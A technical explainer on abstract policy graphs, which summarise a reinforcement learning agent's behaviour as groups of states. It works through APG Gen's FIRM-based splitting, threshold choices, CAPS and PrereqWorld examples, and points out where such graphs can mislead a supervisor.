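# Abstract policy graphs: summarising a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour as labelled groups of states

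## What an abstract policy graph is and what it is for

An abstract policy graph is a diagram that summarises how a trained software agent behaves. Each node stands for a group of situations that the agent treats alike. The arrows between nodes show which action the agent takes and how likely that action is to lead to each next node. Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced the term in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They intended the graph for a human supervisor who must decide whether to trust an agent but cannot read its decision rule from the neural network that encodes it.

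### Reinforcement learning, with a car on a hill

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without showing it the right action. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Sutton and Barto (2018) stress in the introduction to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that an action can affect rewards long after the agent takes it. This delay makes it hard to judge a single action.

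A small test problem, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, shows why. A car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Each time step gives a reward of −1, so a good agent arrives quickly, and a run ends at the flag or after 200 steps. One push from the engine changes the car's velocity by 0.001, while the slope can change it by up to 0.0025 per step. The published equations imply that the slope's pull is stronger than the engine's push everywhere between positions −0.39 and 0.39, which is most of the climb. The agent therefore has to drive away from the flag, up the left slope, and gain speed on the way back down.

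A state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the car's position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). An action is one of the choices open to the agent, here push left, push right or coast. The policy is the rule, fixed or probabilistic, by which the agent picks an action in each state. For example, part of a policy might be to coast when the car is high on the left slope and moving slowly.

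The value function is the agent's estimate of the future reward it will collect from a state if it follows its policy. If the car needs 47 more steps to reach the flag, the value of its state is −47. The action-value function gives the same kind of estimate for taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. If pushing left first would make the trip 60 steps long, that action has a value of −60. Many agents also use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 47-step trip has a value of about −37.6 instead of −47.

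A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, where the next state depends only on the present one. Once the policy is fixed, the car's journey is a Markov chain, because position and velocity together determine what can come next. Position alone is not enough, since a car at −0.5 may be rolling either way. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires a state to include everything about the past that affects the future. Grouping states discards some of that information, so a graph of groups is usually only approximately a Markov chain.

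### Why explain a whole policy

Much of the earlier work on explaining such agents dealt with one decision at a time, typically by producing a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the input that most influenced an action. For a car high on the left slope, the map might show that velocity mattered more than position. The supervisor would still not know that the car is about to coast down through the valley and up the other side, or whether it would do the same from a different start. *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019) distinguishes the two kinds of explanation by time: an explanation of a single decision covers a choice already made, while a strategy summary describes in advance what the agent is likely to do.

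Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call descriptions of long-term behaviour "policy-level" explanations and consider them critical for judging an agent's overall competence. They also found that these explanations were less studied, with nine such works in a table drawn from a sample of 49 papers. Topin and Veloso co-wrote the survey, so it is not an independent assessment of their approach.

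A graph of a whole policy with one node for every grounded state, meaning every actual state of the environment, is usually too large to be useful to a person. McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022) point out in *CAPS* that a single run of 100 time steps can need 100 nodes. In Mountain Car, a second run from a slightly different starting point would add mostly new nodes, because position and velocity vary continuously and rarely repeat. The largest problem on which Topin and Veloso tried their method has 1,073,741,824 states.

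### The graph itself

Each node in an abstract policy graph is an abstract state, which is a group of grounded states. A mapping assigns each grounded state to its group. Ideally, the states in a group are interchangeable. Topin and Veloso take this to mean that, whichever of those states the agent starts from, it has roughly the same probability of taking any given action after any given number of steps. The edges show the agent's actions and the probabilities of moving between groups.

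A factory problem from the same paper is small enough to work through by hand. There are four items, and the agent can hold at most one of each. Item 4 needs no ingredients. Making item 3 uses up an item 4, and making either item 1 or item 2 uses up an item 3 and an item 4. The goal is to make item 1. A state records which items are in stock, so there are sixteen states, eight of them without item 1. Starting with nothing, an agent that wastes no steps makes item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again, then item 1.

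Those eight states fall into four groups:

- With neither item 3 nor item 4 in stock, the agent makes item 4.
- With item 4 but not item 3, it makes item 3.
- With item 3 but not item 4, it makes item 4.
- With both, it makes item 1 and the task ends.

The graph is a line of these four nodes followed by a fifth that marks the end, and every arrow has probability 1. Item 2 does not appear in the graph because having it in stock does not affect what the agent does. A supervisor can check the graph against the recipe in a few seconds.

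Arrows can have probabilities other than 1 when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose making item 3 leaves item 4 intact one time in four. The node "item 4 but not item 3" then has two outgoing arrows, one with probability 0.75 to "item 3 but not item 4" and one with probability 0.25 directly to "both". In this toy problem, these probabilities hold for every state in the node. In most problems they vary from state to state, so the number on the arrow is an average over the recorded states in the group and may be wrong for any particular one.

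The graph should be small enough to read and detailed enough to be accurate, and these aims conflict. In the version without chance, suppose the eight states turn up equally often. Collapsing everything into one node leaves "make item 4" as the best guess, which is right in four states out of eight. Merging only the two nodes in which the agent makes item 4 gives a graph that still predicts the next action correctly every time. But the merged node has two outgoing arrows with probability 0.5 each, and the graph contains a loop between "make item 4" and "make item 3" that could repeat several times, although the real agent never goes round it twice.

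The usual measure of accuracy is fidelity, the share of steps on which the graph predicts the action the agent takes. The merged graph has perfect fidelity but misleads its reader about the order of events, so fidelity alone does not cover everything a supervisor wants from the graph. McCalmone and colleagues describe the same conflict, in which errors in the displayed policy and transitions shrink as the number of nodes grows, but a human reader needs few nodes. Their method balances the two with a score that adds a penalty for each extra node.

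### Three orders of work

Every method has to sort states into groups and give the reader a way to describe each group. The descriptions usually draw on binary features, which are yes-or-no properties of a state such as "velocity is above zero". A binary feature with a human-readable name, such as "moving right slowly", is called a predicate. All the features or predicates available to a summary make up its feature vocabulary. The methods differ mainly in when they use this vocabulary.

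The most direct method is to define named predicates first, then group the states for which the same predicates are true. For Mountain Car, McCalmone and colleagues use five predicates for position, such as "High up on the left slope", and five for velocity. If exactly one of each applies at any moment, grouping by them would give at most 25 nodes, each already labelled by its predicates. The weakness is that the person who writes the predicates also decides where the groups divide. If the agent acts on a distinction that no predicate captures, states with different actions end up in the same node. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026; first released in 2025) lists three works that build graphs from predefined predicates, two of them for several agents acting together.

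APG Gen, Topin and Veloso's algorithm, also starts from given binary features, but it chooses which ones to use based on the agent's behaviour. It first separates states by the action the agent takes, then repeatedly splits groups on the feature with the highest importance, a score for how much the feature's value shifts the value function within a group. It does not split on features that have no importance in any group. Each node has an exact description in terms of the features that produced it. For example, in one eight-item factory problem, a node covers all states with items 2 and 3 in stock, where the agent always makes item 1.

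CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) first groups recorded states by similarity, at several levels of detail, and then labels the groups using predicates from the user. A poor predicate can therefore spoil a label without changing the graph's predictions. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) emphasise this advantage in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*. The drawback is that the labels describe the groups less precisely, because the clustering doesn't use the predicates.

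*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) mixes these orders. It converts states into predicate values and then runs a standard clustering algorithm on those values. As in the predicate-based graphs, the vocabulary is set before the states are grouped, but states with different predicate values can still share a group.

The choice of order also determines what someone must have in hand before starting:

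| Order of work | From the agent | From a person |
|---|---|---|
| Named predicates, then groups | Recorded transitions (state, action, next state), if observation is to supply the edges | The predicates, before any grouping |
| APG Gen | A non-random policy, its value function and recorded transitions | Binary features and a threshold for when to stop splitting |
| CAPS | Fewer than 500 time steps, each with the state, action, next state, value and a measure of how decided the policy is | Predicates, sorted into sets whose members cannot be true together |

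APG Gen can reuse transitions recorded during training because it discards those in which the current policy would choose a different action. Neither APG Gen nor CAPS needs a model of the environment's rules.

McCalmone and colleagues present clustering as a way to avoid engineering features by hand, but it mostly shifts that work to the predicates, since someone still has to turn each one into a test on the state. Even "At the bottom" takes some care, because their description of Mountain Car puts the bottom of the valley at position 0, while the Farama Foundation's equations put the lowest point near −0.52. They also object that Topin and Veloso's graph means little beyond its shape, since the nodes have no labels in natural language. This is a fair criticism of the published drawings, which give each node only a number and the action the agent takes there. It applies less to the method,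 because where the binary features have clear names, the exact description of each node is already close to a label.

### Behaviour, not the computation behind it

All three approaches, as described here, use the states the agent met and the actions it took. APG Gen and CAPS also use value estimates from training. None of them examines the neural network's weights or internal activity, so replacing the network with a lookup table that gave the same actions and values would not change the graph. Saying that an agent "treats two states alike" is therefore a claim about its actions and expected rewards, and the network may still represent the two states quite differently.

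Milani and colleagues make this point about a related technique, which converts a network with internal memory into a machine with a handful of states. They write that the agent acts as if it were following the machine, but "it is not internally behaving this way". By contrast, a study cited in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) looked inside a language model to examine how it approximates a reinforcement learning algorithm. The study used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler components.

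Saulières classes policy graphs as surrogate models, which are interpretable stand-ins for a policy that people cannot read. The survey covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and how they explain it. Decision trees are the most common surrogates for whole policies, with 17 works. Nine works use graphs, and five of those, including APG Gen and CAPS, compute abstract states. Saulières reserves the heading "policy summary" for other methods, chiefly those that pick out informative sequences or critical moments from an agent's runs, so policy graphs are not listed there.

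A stand-in built from records of an agent's behaviour also lacks whatever the records leave out. Milani and colleagues warn that a surrogate trained to imitate an agent learns only from the states in the example runs and may fail in new situations. The same caution applies to a graph built from a few hundred time steps. Mountain Car limits each run to 200 steps, so 500 steps amount to two and a half full-length runs, all of which would normally start near the bottom of the valley. If the car never moved left at high speed on the right-hand slope, the graph contains no evidence about what the agent would do there.

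## Scoring how much each feature matters to the agent

APG Gen uses the Feature Importance Ranking Measure (FIRM) to choose which binary feature to split on and to decide when to stop splitting. Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) introduced FIRM in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* to explain trained prediction models of any kind, such as classifiers of DNA sequences. Topin and Veloso chose it because it is fast to compute exactly for binary features.

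### The formula

FIRM needs a set of states c, a feature f and a function g that assigns a number to each state. In APG Gen, g is the agent's value function. The first step is to sort the states in c by their value of f and take the average of g in each pile. This average is the conditional expected score:

q(v) = average of g(s) over the states s in c where f has the value v

If all the averages are equal, f says nothing about the average value of a state. The importance of f is the standard deviation of the averages, with each one weighted by how common its feature value is:

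I = √Var[q(f(s))]

Topin and Veloso call this a variance in their text, but their formula takes the square root.

A binary feature has only two averages. Let q₀ be the average value of the states where the feature is false and q₁ the average where it is true, and let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the two kinds of state. The overall average is p₀q₀ + p₁q₁. The distance from q₀ to that average is p₁(q₀ − q₁), and the distance from q₁ is p₀(q₀ − q₁). Squaring both distances, weighting them by p₀ and p₁ and adding them up gives p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁)². The square root is the binary form of FIRM:

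I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

A negative score means that states with the feature have higher values on average. APG Gen splits on the feature whose score has the largest absolute value, if that exceeds a threshold, ε. It estimates p₀ and p₁ from the recorded transitions, so they depend on how often the agent visited each kind of state.

CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, uses the square of this score to choose its splits when it predicts a number. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, call this squared score the impurity decrease. The two formulas imply that, within each group, APG Gen chooses splits just as a regression tree for the value function would, so some known weaknesses of such trees also apply to APG Gen.

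### Turning a state into yes-or-no features

Many environments describe a state with numbers or categories, which someone must first convert into binary features. Zien and colleagues suggest one feature for each value of a category, such as "the door is red" and "the door is blue". For an ordered quantity, they suggest one feature for each possible value, indicating whether the quantity is below it. A continuous quantity needs cut-offs, which give features such as "velocity is above zero".

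The agent does not take these features as input. In Mountain Car, its policy and value function would still use the exact position and velocity, and APG Gen would use the binary features only to sort states into groups. This works because FIRM can score a feature that the model does not use as an input. Zien and colleagues showed this by inserting the sequence GATTACA into random DNA, usually with one letter changed, and training a classifier on 2,500 sequences with the pattern and 2,500 without it. The classifier relied largely on shorter fragments, and its weights for the full sequence were erratic. FIRM still identified GATTACA as the most important sequence of its length, because a feature's score includes the effects of other features that correlate with it.

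The same property can mislead someone reading a policy graph. If a warning light comes on exactly when fuel is low, "the light is on" and "fuel is low" get the same score, even if the agent has no access to the light. A node description that mentions the light would identify the right states but not show what the agent responds to.

### Value as a stand-in for behaviour

Topin and Veloso's ideal is a group whose states all lead to the same later actions. Testing for this directly would require known transitions for every state and an expectation over all future states, which often takes a lot of computation. They use the value function instead because it depends on the policy, already averages over the future and is usually available after training. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar future rewards, "so are likely treated similarly by the agent". They offer this as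 an intuition rather than a guarantee, and note that a different measure could replace the value function.

States with equal values can still lead to different behaviour. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a self-driving car that follows a road sign at a junction where the left and right routes are equally long. The sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect its expected reward. Suppose APG Gen groups the states one step before the junction, where the car can already see the sign and always drives forward. If the sign points each way half the time, the sign's direction scores 0 and all these states stay in one group. The graph then shows a 50% chance of each turn, as if the car chose at random.

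The agent can also behave the same way in states with different values. If the only road to the destination has a toll of 5 half the time, the car drives the same way whether or not there is a toll. The feature "there is a toll" still scores 2.5, so with a threshold of 1, APG Gen would create two nodes that describe identical driving.

Some measures track behaviour more closely. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a policy similarity metric, a distance between two states based on how differently the optimal policy acts in them and in the states that follow. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) gives a version for any chosen policy, as required for summarising a trained agent. This version is close to Topin and Veloso's ideal, but it compares two states at a time, whereas FIRM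 requires one number per state.

Bisimulation metrics are an older family of distances between states. According to *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), states that are close under these metrics have similar optimal values. APG Gen would need the converse, that states with similar values behave alike, and the junction is a counterexample. The metrics also take a lot of computation.

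Scoring the agent's next action would take less work. For each recorded transition, g could be 1 if the agent would turn left in the following state and 0 otherwise. The direction of the sign would then score 0.5 instead of 0. Beechey and colleagues score features by their effect on the current action, but here the score has to look one step ahead because APG Gen separates states by their current action, so that action is the same throughout each group.

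Scoring on action values would not help at the junction, where both turns are equally good, but it helps in other situations. The value of a state equals the action value of the action the agent takes there, so only the values of the other actions add information. Suppose two states both have a value of −5, but the best alternative action has a value of −6 in the first and −50 in the second. A score based on the alternative would separate them, and a supervisor would probably want to know that a mistake loses much more reward in the second state.

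### The threshold

Topin and Veloso interpret the score of a binary feature as the expected change in value if the feature switches from 0 to 1. They therefore set ε to the smallest difference in action value between the best and second-best actions. In their factory problems ε is 1, the value lost by wasting a step.

The score is smaller than the expected change they describe. Zien and colleagues interpret the score as the change in the average when the feature changes by one standard deviation. For a feature coded as 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p₀p₁), which is at most 0.5, so the score is at most half the gap between the two averages.

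This matters even in the four-item factory problem. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step that finishes the task. The agent makes item 4 both when it has neither item 3 nor item 4 (value −3) and when it has item 3 but not item 4 (value −1). If the two situations are equally common, the importance of "item 3 is in stock" is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The rule also gives ε = 1, and the published algorithm splits only when the importance is greater than ε, so it keeps the two situations together and produces the misleading merged graph described earlier. Topin and Veloso do not report this result, which is calculated here from their published formula and pseudocode.

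The score also depends on how the runs are recorded. If the records include every visit in complete runs from random starting states, the agent has item 3 in three-quarters of the group and the score falls to about 0.87. Setting ε to 0.5 would recover the intended four groups in both cases.

The rule for choosing ε also causes trouble when two actions are equally good. The smallest difference is then 0, so APG Gen would split on every feature with a score above zero, even when that score comes only from small errors in a learned value function. A practitioner would do better to try several thresholds and check how the graph changes.

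### Rare features

Suppose a delivery robot's battery is low in 1% of the states in a group, and those states are worth 10 less on average. The importance of "battery is low" is 10 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.995. With ε = 1, APG Gen does not split on it, although the gap is ten times the threshold. The rarer a feature is, the larger the gap has to be:

| Share of states with the feature | Value gap needed to exceed ε = 1 |
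|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 |

APG Gen's initial separation by action reduces this problem. If the robot immediately turns towards a charger when its battery is low, those states go into a different group from the start. The problem remains if the robot keeps driving forward at first and turns towards the charger later. Splitting on another feature can also reveal that the battery matters, because APG Gen recalculates the scores in each new group. If the battery is low in 20% of the states on one long route, the same gap gives a score of 4 in that group.

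Encoding can make a feature rare. A categorical feature with 100 equally common values becomes 100 indicators, each true in 1% of states. Merging values that affect the agent in the same way would raise the scores.

Lowering ε catches more rare features but also adds nodes. To split on a feature that is true in 1% of states and has a value gap of 2, ε must be below about 0.2. At that threshold, a feature that is true in half the states needs a gap of about 0.4 to cause a split. A more targeted check is to list the features with a large gap between q₀ and q₁, whatever their score, and look at the states that produce each gap. In a set of 500 records, 1% is only five states, so some of those gaps will be due to chance.

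### Features that matter only together

FIRM can also give a score of 0 to a feature that affects the value of every state. Suppose a robot is carrying a key towards a locked door. The key and the door can each be red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. If the colours differ, the robot has to swap keys at a rack beside the door, which takes four extra steps. In either case, its next action is to move forward. The values are:

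| | Red door | Blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Red key | −4 | −8 |
| Blue key | −8 | −4 |

The value depends on whether the key and the door are the same colour. The average value is −6 for red keys, blue keys, red doors and blue doors, so the features "the key is red" and "the door is red" both score 0 and APG Gen does not split the group. But changing the key's colour would change the value by 4 in every state. A low score therefore does not mean that switching the feature would have a small effect, although Topin and Veloso assume it does when they justify their threshold.

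Tan and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for tree-growing algorithms that score one feature at a time. Neither the door's colour nor the key's colour looks worth splitting on first, but once the tree has split on one, the other scores 2 in each half. For independent and equally common features, Tan and colleagues give an upper limit on the probability that the path to a given state includes a split on either of the two relevant features. With 100 features and 1,000 records, the limit is about 24%. Lowering ε is therefore a poor remedy, because the algorithm would mostly split on irrelevant features that happened to score above zero.

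A feature can also matter because it corrects another one. Suppose one sensor's reading is the distance plus random error, and a second sensor's reading is only that error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, even though the second reading alone contains no information about the distance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show that FIRM gives such a feature a score of 0. They consider this correct because they define an important feature as one with a statistical link to the target. But a supervisor who wants to know which sensors the agent depends on would need to know about the second one.

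Several methods can detect features that work together:

- **Score pairs as features.** Zien and colleagues allow features built from two others, including "exactly one of these is true". In the example, "the key and door have different colours" scores 2.
- **Plan two splits at once.** *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that a tree which looks further ahead can perfectly classify data of this kind, while an ordinary tree picks its first split arbitrarily.
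- **Measure the total effect.** *META-ANOVA* (2024) uses a score that holds all other features fixed, measures how much the output varies with the remaining one, and averages the result. This score is zero only if the output does not depend on the feature at all. In the example the variance is 4 for each door colour. Estimating it from an agent's records requires states that differ in only one feature, which may be hard to find.

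*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes another test, which checks whether the importance of one feature changes with the value of another. The test uses standard deviations, which have no sign, so it would miss the interaction between the key's colour and the door's, because the key's colour has an importance of 2 for both door colours. FIRM's signed binary form would show the interaction, because the score is +2 for one door colour and −2 for the other.

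Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms*, extended FIRM to detect such interactions. They found the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of samples, and used 1,000 samples in their experiments.

For a policy graph, scoring pairs is probably the most useful option, since "the colours differ" also describes the node clearly to the reader. Fifteen features form 105 pairs, so adding one new feature per pair brings the total to 120. APG Gen's worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of features, so this eightfold increase could make it take up to 64 times as long. Testing only the pairs that a person could easily name would limit both the running time and the number of accidental splits.

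## Splitting states into groups and drawing the graph

To build its graph, APG Gen first divides recorded states into groups, using the importance scores to choose the splits. It then counts how often the agent moved from one group to another. Each record holds a state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag for whether the task ended there.

### From records to groups

The grouping stage has five steps:

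1. Check what the current policy would do in each recorded state, and discard the record if the recorded action is different.
2. Put the remaining records into one group per action.
3. Calculate the importance of every feature within every group.
4. Find the highest score, ignoring its sign. If it is greater than ε, split that group into the states where the feature is false and the states where it is true, then calculate the scores for the two new groups.
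5. Repeat step 4 until no score in any group is greater than ε.

Step 1 lets APG Gen reuse a record from training if the trained agent would take the same action in that state, even if it would never reach that state. Such records affect the scores and the probabilities on the arrows, so a supervisor who wants a graph of normal operation should record new runs with the finished policy.

Step 2 ensures that the action shown on a node is correct for every recorded state in it, so the later splits cannot improve the prediction of the current action. They only separate states with different expected rewards, which usually have different futures.

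The scores in one group do not depend on the other groups, so a program could finish splitting one group before starting on the next and get the same result. The order of splits within a group matters, because APG Gen never reverses a split. Topin and Veloso believe this greedy order causes their method's mistakes about which features are important.

*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) instead considers actions and values together. It grows a decision tree in which each split has to make the groups more uniform in the agent's action, the value, and the change in the state from one step to the next. The user sets the weight of each. The tree stops growing at a chosen number of groups instead of at a threshold. The method needs no access to the agent, because it estimates values from the rewards in the records.

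The drawback is that a group can contain several actions. Bewley and Lawry tested the trade-off on a simulated vehicle on a straight road, with 10,000 samples for each of four reward functions. With enough groups, trees that gave equal weight to all three criteria predicted actions almost as well as trees built only to predict actions. The difference was largest at around 50 to 100 groups, which is a lot for a person to read.

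### Counting the arrows

APG Gen next makes a lookup table that gives the group of each recorded state. It goes through the records in each group, looks up the group of each next state and adds to the count for the arrow between the two groups. If 30 of the 40 records in a group lead to another group, the arrow to that group has a probability of 0.75. CAPS, by McCalmon and colleagues, reuses this counting procedure but puts the actions on the arrows instead of the nodes.

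Records in which the task ended lead to an extra dummy node that stands for termination. This node has an arrow to itself with probability 1, because every state in a Markov chain must have a next state. If a program records the 200-step time limit in Mountain Car as the end of the task, the graph will wrongly show the car finishing from wherever it was in the valley when time ran out.

The lookup table contains only states that have a surviving record of their own, and the published pseudocode does not cover the case where a next state is missing. This rarely happens in complete runs of the current policy, since each next state is also the start of the following record, but discarding records can cause it. Suppose that during training the agent went from state A to state B and then to state C, but the current policy would act differently in B. APG Gen keeps the record from A to B and discards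 the one from B to C. The record from A then lists B as its next state, but B has no entry in the table.

The splitting rules can fill this gap. A program can compute the policy's action in B, start from the group for that action, and check B's features against each split until it reaches a final group. Bewley and Lawry place new states similarly, by following their tree from the top. The method fails only if no surviving record contains the action. But it does not check whether B's value is close to the values in its new group, so it is a good idea to mark these placements as guesses. Dropping records with a missing next state would be worse, because it would bias the probabilities towards well-recorded destinations.

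McCalmone and colleagues write that APG Gen attempts to memorise pairs of states and actions, which is a fair description of the lookup table. But the splitting rules also apply to states that are not in the table.

The paper's pseudocode has two small errors that an implementation should correct. After a split, it stores one new group's scores at the position of an existing group. It also divides by zero when a feature is true in every state of a group, where the score should be 0.

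### Running time

Topin and Veloso prove that the running time is O(|F|²·samples), where |F| is the number of features and "samples" is the number of records. In the worst case, doubling the records doubles the time and doubling the features quadruples it.

The proof uses two facts. Scoring all the features in a group takes one pass through its records, with one small calculation per feature for each record. Once APG Gen has split a group on a feature, that feature has the same value throughout each half, so it can't cause another split there. A record can therefore go through at most |F| splits, and each split takes |F| calculations for that record.

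With 15 features and 8,192 records, there are at most about 1.8 million of these small calculations, which is very little work for a modern computer. Computing the values may take longer if they come from a large neural network. The pseudocode evaluates the value function again in every pass, but a program can store the values from the first pass and reuse them.

The number of records can be a bigger problem than the number of features. Topin and Veloso's largest test problem has 30 binary features, and they set the number of records at half the number of non-terminal states (states in which the task is not yet over), or about 268 million. Going from 15 features to 30 multiplies the |F|² part by 4, but it multiplies the number of records by 32,768 if the sample has to cover the same share of the states.

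### PrereqWorld

The factory problem from the first section is an instance of PrereqWorld, a family of test problems that Topin and Veloso designed for APG Gen. Instances differ in the number of items and in the ingredients, or prerequisites, that each item needs. The requirements are never circular. Trying to make an item already in stock, or one whose prerequisites are missing, wastes a step.

The setting ρ is the probability that a prerequisite survives when the agent uses it. At ρ = 0 the agent always uses up the prerequisites and nothing is random. With m items there are 2ᵐ states, so the problem is easy to enlarge. It is useful as a test mainly because the dependencies are known, so a person can check whether the graph shows them. Topin and Veloso computed the best policy and its values with value iteration, a standard algorithm that needs the environment's rules, so these tests do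 not include the errors of a learned value function.

In the four-item instance, item 1 is the goal and needs items 3 and 4, and item 3 needs item 4. A state is a row of four digits, one per item, with 1 for "in stock". For example, 0010 means that the agent has only item 3. With ρ = 0 and one record for each of the eight non-terminal states, the records are:

| State | Action | Next state | Value |
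|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Make item 4 | 0001 | −3 |
| 0001 | Make item 3 | 0010 | −2 |
| 0010 | Make item 4 | 0011 | −1 |
| 0011 | Make item 1 | 1000 (end) | 0 |
| 0100 | Make item 4 | 0101 | −3 |
| 0101 | Make item 3 | 0110 | −2 |
| 0110 | Make item 4 | 0111 | −1 |
| 0111 | Make item 1 | 1100 (end) | 0 |

All of these records match the policy, so APG Gen keeps them and groups them by action. The agent makes item 4 in 0000, 0010, 0100 and 0110, makes item 3 in 0001 and 0101, makes item 1 in 0011 and 0111, and never makes item 2.

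The two states in which the agent makes item 3 have the same value, as do the two in which it makes item 1, so every feature in those groups scores 0. In the group that makes item 4, item 3 scores exactly 1, as calculated earlier. Item 2 scores 0, because the average value is −2 with or without it. Items 1 and 4 are missing from all four states and also score 0.

### The same agent at two thresholds

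At ε = 1, Topin and Veloso's setting, a score of 1 is not enough for a split. APG Gen stops with three groups and draws these arrows:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Make item 4 | Make item 3 | 0.5 |
| Make item 4 | Make item 1 | 0.5 |
| Make item 3 | Make item 4 | 1 |
| Make item 1 | End | 1 |

This is the merged graph described earlier, which leaves out whether the agent already has item 3.

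Suppose a supervisor uses the graph to predict what the agent will do when it starts with nothing in stock. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives:

- a 50% chance that it makes item 4 and then item 1, which is impossible without item 3;
- a 25% chance that it makes items 4, 3, 4 and 1, which is what it always does;
- a 25% chance that it makes item 3 at least twice before it makes item 1, which it never does.

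These paths average four steps, the same number the agent actually takes, so comparing average run lengths would not reveal the problem.

With ε slightly below 1, such as 0.9, APG Gen splits the group on item 3 and recovers the original line of four nodes, where every arrow has probability 1. This comparison follows from Topin and Veloso's formula and pseudocode, but they do not report it.

The exact tie is possible because the values are exact. With a learned value function, the score might be 0.98 or 1.03, and a tiny error would determine which graph the supervisor sees. Limiting the number of groups avoids this problem, but the user would have to know the right number, which here is four. Under Bewley and Lawry's rules, a tree with four groups and some weight on each criterion would separate these states correctly, since only items 3 and 4 make the groups more uniform.

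If the world has no randomness and the policy is fixed, each state has exactly one next state. Two arrows out of the same node therefore mean that the group is too broad, because it contains states with different futures. A supervisor can lower ε until no such nodes remain or the graph becomes too large to read. This check doesn't work in a random world, where arrows with probabilities below 1 are normal.

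### Describing the nodes

Topin and Veloso describe each abstract state with two conditions. A recorded state belongs to the group if and only if the agent takes the group's action there and the state has the right value for every feature that APG Gen split on to create the group. At ε = 0.9, for example, one description is "the agent makes item 4, and item 3 is not in stock".

These descriptions can leave out the most useful information. The group in which the agent makes item 1 comes directly from the initial grouping by action, which uses no features. APG Gen never splits this group, so the only recorded condition is that the agent makes item 1, which does not tell the supervisor when the agent does so.

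The missing information is still in the records, since items 3 and 4 are in stock in both states of the group. A program can find it by listing the features that have the same value throughout a group but vary in the records as a whole:

| Group at ε = 0.9 | Feature used for splitting | Features constant in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Make item 4, states 0000 and 0100 | Item 3 missing | Items 3 and 4 missing |
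| Make item 3, states 0001 and 0101 | None | Item 3 missing, item 4 in stock |
| Make item 4, states 0010 and 0110 | Item 3 in stock | Item 3 in stock, item 4 missing |
| Make item 1, states 0011 and 0111 | None | Items 3 and 4 in stock |

The last column gives the full condition for each group and matches the recipe.

In Topin and Veloso's eight-item problem, the node for all states with items 2 and 3 in stock also seems to need this extra step. The agent makes item 1 in these states, which finishes the task with a reward of 0, so they all have a value of 0 and no feature can score above 0. The pseudocode would therefore never split the group on item 2 or item 3, and the node's description must have come from somewhere else.

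The same gap affects a stronger claim in the paper, that the agent is "oblivious" to changes in any feature outside the description. In state 0011, the agent makes item 1, and the recorded description includes no features. But if item 4 disappears, the agent makes item 4 instead. The claim can hold only for changes that don't alter the current action.

A feature can also be constant within a group by chance. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour and is true half the time. In a group of five independent records, it has a 6.25% chance of taking the same value in all five. With 15 such features, the average group of this size would have almost one false condition in its description. With ten records per group, the average falls to about 0.03. The number of records is therefore worth showing next to each description.

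Some conditions do not appear as constant features. Suppose a car brakes when the light is red or when a pedestrian is in the road. The braking group includes states with a green light and states with an empty road, so neither feature is constant. A small decision tree that predicts the action from the binary features would describe this group better.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs*, by Topin, Milani and colleagues, goes further and trains agents whose policy is itself a decision tree, so the conditions for every action are explicit and exact. On a seven-item version of PrereqWorld, these trees were about four levels deep, compared with about six for trees that imitated an expert policy, and the rewards were close to the best possible. The tree gives the action in each state but not what happens afterwards, so it does not replace the graph.

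### The Markov assumption

A reader who multiplies the probabilities along a path of several arrows relies on the Markov assumption that the next abstract state depends only on the present one, not on how the agent got there. APG Gen does not need this assumption to form the groups or count the arrows. Even without it, the probabilities on a group's arrows are correct for where a record picked at random from that group leads.

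The three-group graph shows why this can fail. Half the records for "make item 4" lead to "make item 3". But an agent that has just come from "make item 3" always has item 3 in stock, so its next step is always "make item 1". After the first step, the agent is in one of the states that the previous group leads to, rather than a random state of its current group.

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give an even smaller example. From a starting state, action *a* leads to state 2a and action *b* leads to state 2b. Action *a* then leads from 2a to state 3, but from 2b to state 4. If 2a and 2b are in the same group, predicting where action *a* will lead from that group requires knowing the previous action, even though the original world is completely predictable.

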